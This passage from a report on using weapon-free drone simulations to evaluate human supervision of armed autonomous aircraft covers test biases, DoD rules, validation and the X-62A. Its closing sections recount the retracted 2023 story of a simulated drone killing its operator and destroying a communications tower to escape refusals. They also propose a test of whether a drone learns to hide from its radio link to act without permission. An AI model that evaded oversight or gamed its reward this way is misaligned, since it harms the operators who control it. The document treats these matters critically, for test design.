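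The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The bridge simulation requires no such comparison, so it doesn't measure legal judgment, and it understates the time and effort an operator of an armed system needs. Researchers could ban the drones from photographing the houses beside the bridge and see whether busy supervisors still enforced the rule. That would test whether people remember a rule under pressure, which is easier than weighing lives against destroying a launcher.

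Operators can also reverse their mistakes at the bridge. Suppose they notice half of their mistaken approvals within 5 seconds and the other half after 20 seconds. At the bridge, they can call the drone back every time. If an armed jet fires 8 seconds after approval, they can prevent only half of the mistaken attacks. Researchers can remove much of this bias by counting a correction only if it comes before a weapon would have left the aircraft.

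Deception probably biases the results most, making them look too good. Simulated faults often happen at random, but an enemy chooses them, for instance by jamming the link just as an operator tries to cancel an attack. The Department of Defense counts decoys, jamming and spoofing (false signals) among the causes of a weapon's failure. A weapon-free simulation can include an opponent who paints false cracks on the bridge or jams the drones. But that opponent tries only what the researchers have thought of, and a real enemy may find other methods after studying the aircraft for months.

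Fear could bias the results either way, because a frightened operator may approve an attack too quickly or freeze. Fatigue has a more predictable effect. Volunteers in a seven-minute session are fresher than a crew at the end of a night shift, so short sessions make the design look better than it is. Researchers can reproduce fatigue without weapons by running long shifts. Differences in training could make the design look worse, since experienced crews may do better than volunteers. The Department of Defense calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators when it tests AI-enabled systems, and similar measurements could show how a volunteer's stress compares with a crew's in a military exercise.

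The simulation also leaves out pressure from command. A volunteer can refuse every request without consequence, but an officer whose commander wants 300 targets by morning may face consequences for refusing, so the simulation probably overestimates how readily officers would refuse. However, an officer who could face an inquiry also has a reason to be careful that the volunteer lacks.

Some of these biases make a design look better than it is and others make it look worse, so a fixed reduction, such as halving the number of aircraft per operator, cannot correct for them.

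### Measured against the directive

The table assumes that the simulation uses the same interface and supervision software as the armed aircraft. With different software, even the rows marked "yes" would be doubtful.

| What the directive requires | Can a weapon-free simulation support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Yes, for functions that don't involve weapons | Operators can stop, recall and take over a harmless drone |
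| Feedback on the system's status | Yes, except the weapon's status | Testers can check whether operators know which drone is lost |
| An interface that trained operators readily understand | Partly | The display shows no targets, and volunteers may lack the training |
| Limits on time and area | Partly | The test shows whether the aircraft keeps to them, not whether its missile does |
| Technology that relevant personnel can audit | Partly | Logs cover requests and answers, not why software identified a target |
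| Protection against interference | Partly | Testers can attack the radio link and shared software, but not the weapon's controls |
| Operator training | Partly | Operators practise supervision, but not the rules of engagement |
| Tests of new operating states after a software change | Partly | The test covers states such as search, but not weapon release |
| Performance against adaptive adversaries | No | A simulated opponent can expose faults, but can't show that the weapon works in combat |
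| Attention to risks to non-targets | No | The simulation has no targets, so it has no non-targets |
| Legal review | No | Lawyers have to review an actual weapon and its intended use |
| Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | No | Nobody decides to use force |

Success in the first few rows would not count as compliance with the directive. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so an unarmed drone can neither meet nor violate it, and advertising one as "compliant with 3000.09" would be meaningless. If the Pentagon later armed the drone, the directive would apply to the armed version. The earlier results could help engineers decide what to test first on that version, but they could not replace those tests.

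### What a failed test rules out

Researchers can argue that weapon-free work still rules designs out. Adding weapons, civilians and an enemy makes supervision harder, so a design that fails at the bridge should fail in combat too. Rejecting it early saves money and avoids exposing anyone to a dangerous aircraft.

The argument is sound if the failure comes from the design. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 proposed designs would work in combat, and that a good simulation wrongly fails 2 of those 20 and correctly fails 40 of the other 80. Of the 42 designs that fail the simulation, 40 would not work in combat, but neither would 40 of the 58 that pass. A failure in simulation is therefore stronger evidence about a design than a pass.

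| Result | Designs | Would work in combat | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Failed | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passed | 58 | 18 | 31% |

A design that failed in simulation is very unlikely to work in combat. Passing makes a design more likely to work, but more than two-thirds of the designs that passed would still fail.

Now suppose a fault makes the simulation reject half of all designs at random. It rejects 10 of the 20 good designs and 40 of the 80 bad ones. Of the rejected designs, 20% would have worked, the same share as before the test, so researchers learn nothing about a design from its rejection.

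A simple model of an operator can easily produce a failure that the real system would not have. For instance, the queue model's endless backlog with six drones can't occur if each drone hovers until it gets an answer. A designer who rejected the six-drone design because of that backlog would be rejecting it for a fault in the model. Before rejecting a design, researchers should change the doubtful assumption or repeat the test with human volunteers.

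The harmless task may also be harder in some ways. A volunteer who has looked at photographs of concrete for three hours may miss an alert out of boredom, while an operator watching for an enemy stays attentive. A missed alert in the simulation should therefore prompt another test, but it isn't enough to reject the design.

The simulations' findings about software and communications failures apply best to armed systems. If a stop command arrives too late, or an approval stays valid after the aircraft loses track of the object it applied to, the same fault will matter at least as much when the aircraft carries a missile. Findings about failures of human attention need more checking, because attention depends on what people think is at stake.

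### Comparing a model with reality

Researchers validate a simulation to learn how far they can trust it. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024), an instruction on operational testing, defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". It distinguishes validation from verification, which checks that the model matches its developer's description. For example, a model that correctly applies the half-second radio delay its developer specified passes verification on that point, but it may still be invalid if the real radio takes two seconds.

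The intended use matters because a model that works for one purpose can be useless for another. The bridge simulation might accurately predict how long supervisors take to notice a lost drone but be no help in predicting how many wrong targets they would approve.

The Pentagon's current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual that took effect on 9 December 2024. They apply when the results of a model will stand in for live data that an operational test needs. Live data come from physical systems, whether in tests, training, experiments or combat. A university's bridge simulation doesn't have to follow these rules unless the Pentagon wants to use its results in that way. In outline, the process has five steps:

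1. Testers state what they will use the model for, and how much error they will accept.
2. They choose what to compare, such as response times, and which conditions to vary.
3. They collect live data in matching conditions and compare them with the model's results.
4. They estimate the remaining uncertainty and report the model's limits.
5. The operational test agency decides whether to accredit the model, or accept it for that use.

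Testers must not validate a model with the data they used to build it. If they set a modelled operator's speed by timing 20 pilots, a match with those same pilots proves very little, so they need to check the model against the times of other pilots.

Running a simulation more times cannot fix a wrong assumption in it. The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic error, which doesn't. Ten thousand runs that assume a half-second radio delay might all show a drone stopping short of its boundary, but if the real delay is two seconds, the drone could still cross it.

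The main obstacle to validating simulations of armed aircraft supervision is a lack of live data. To validate a prediction of how often operators reject wrong targets in combat, testers would need to observe operators doing so in comparable conditions. Exercises with trained crews and inert weapons would come much closer than bridge inspections, but participants would know that nobody was going to die. According to the manual, a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation. In other cases, testers can look for partial evidence, such as expert reviews of the model or tests of how much its results change when an assumption is varied.

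The manual also allows testers to validate a model in parts. Weapon-free work is probably most useful to an official test programme here, since harmless flights can supply real data on radio delays, stop commands and how an aircraft behaves when it loses its link. Testers then have to validate the connections between the parts. In one model, an approval might expire after 30 seconds, while in another the operator has a minute to cancel it. Each could be accurate for its own purpose, but the combined model would count cancellations that came too late.

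### Limits on replacing live tests

US law sets a firmer limit for major weapons. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme can't proceed beyond low-rate initial production until it completes initial operational tests. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling or simulation does not count. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) cited the same rule and argued that simulation could help to design and evaluate operational tests but not replace them. Pentagon rules also require initial operational tests to use trained operators in the field, under realistic combat conditions.

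The word "exclusively" still lets testers do much of their work in simulation. They have good reason to, because no test range can reproduce every kind of battle. The *2025 Annual Report* of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) calls modelling and simulation a powerful tool for widening the scope of the office's evaluations. Safety, security, cost and logistics limit live tests, so DOT&E wants investment in rigorously validated simulations.

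People must check that validation, and the office has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and concluded that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" the office can provide, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Some of the remaining staff oversee weapons outside their expertise.

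Fast-track programmes are a particular concern. As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one rapid route, the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times reported that staff had warned the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. The rules require a demonstration as demanding as an initial operational test for any weapon that goes straight from this route to military units. But with so few programmes on the list, a weak simulation could more easily escape independent scrutiny.

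### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, shows what can change when software moves from a simulator to an aircraft. DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, began with simulated dogfights, and in August 2020 a program built by Heron Systems won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position and made head-on gun attacks that training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

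| | 2020 final | December 2022 | 2023 dogfights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Simulated F-16 | X-62A | X-62A |
| Opponent | Human pilot in a simulator | Simulated aircraft | Crewed F-16 |
| People at risk in the air | None | Crew of the X-62A | Crews of both aircraft |
| Weapons | Simulated | Simulated | None fired |

After the December 2022 flights, the test team reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. DARPA said in April 2024 that engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. By then the X-62A had flown nose to nose against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet. The software had to follow safety rules that the 2020 winner could ignore. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but DARPA reported that they never needed to during the dogfights.

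This is good evidence that a team can move air-combat software from simulation to a real aircraft, but only with a lot of further work. The number of changed lines is a poor measure of the simulation's errors, since some changes may have been planned improvements. But if the team had stopped after its five simulated victories, it would not have known which differences between the simulation and the real aircraft mattered.

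The flights are much weaker evidence about supervising an armed drone, because the safety pilot sat in the aircraft, felt it turn and could take control without a radio link. The pilot's job was also to prevent a crash, not to decide whether the other aircraft was a lawful target.

DARPA's programmes relied on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI excludes both reinforcement learning and generative AI, so a programme office that wanted to field a similar AI pilot would have less detailed testing guidance than one fielding an ordinary image recogniser.

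### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

A widely repeated story about a military simulation also involved reinforcement learning. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. According to the summary, the drone killed its operator when the operator refused permission for some attacks. After trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

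News outlets around the world reported Hamilton's story as a test result. The Air Force then said it had run no such simulation. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

The idea behind the story is reasonable, since software trained with rewards does sometimes find ways to earn them that its designers didn't want. But a thought experiment can't show how often this would happen or whether a particular safeguard would prevent it, because someone chose both the drone's behaviour and the ending.

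Department of Defense definitions of "simulation" cover computer models and, in the broadest sense, even exercises and wargames, so a reader can't tell from the word alone what took place. Asking what software ran would have been enough in this case, but a reader who comes across a dramatic result should also ask whether the operator was a person or a model, how many times the result occurred and who kept the log.

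Researchers could test without weapons whether a drone would learn to avoid supervision. They could give a simulated drone inspecting a bridge a point for every close-up photograph and have its supervisor refuse some of its requests to take them. If the drone could take photographs without permission whenever it lost contact, it might learn to fly behind a pier that blocked the radio. Researchers could check the logs of repeated runs to see whether it went there more often as training continued. If it did, designers should not use the same combination of rewards and lost-link rules in an armed aircraft unless they could show that the behaviour came from a fault in the simulation.
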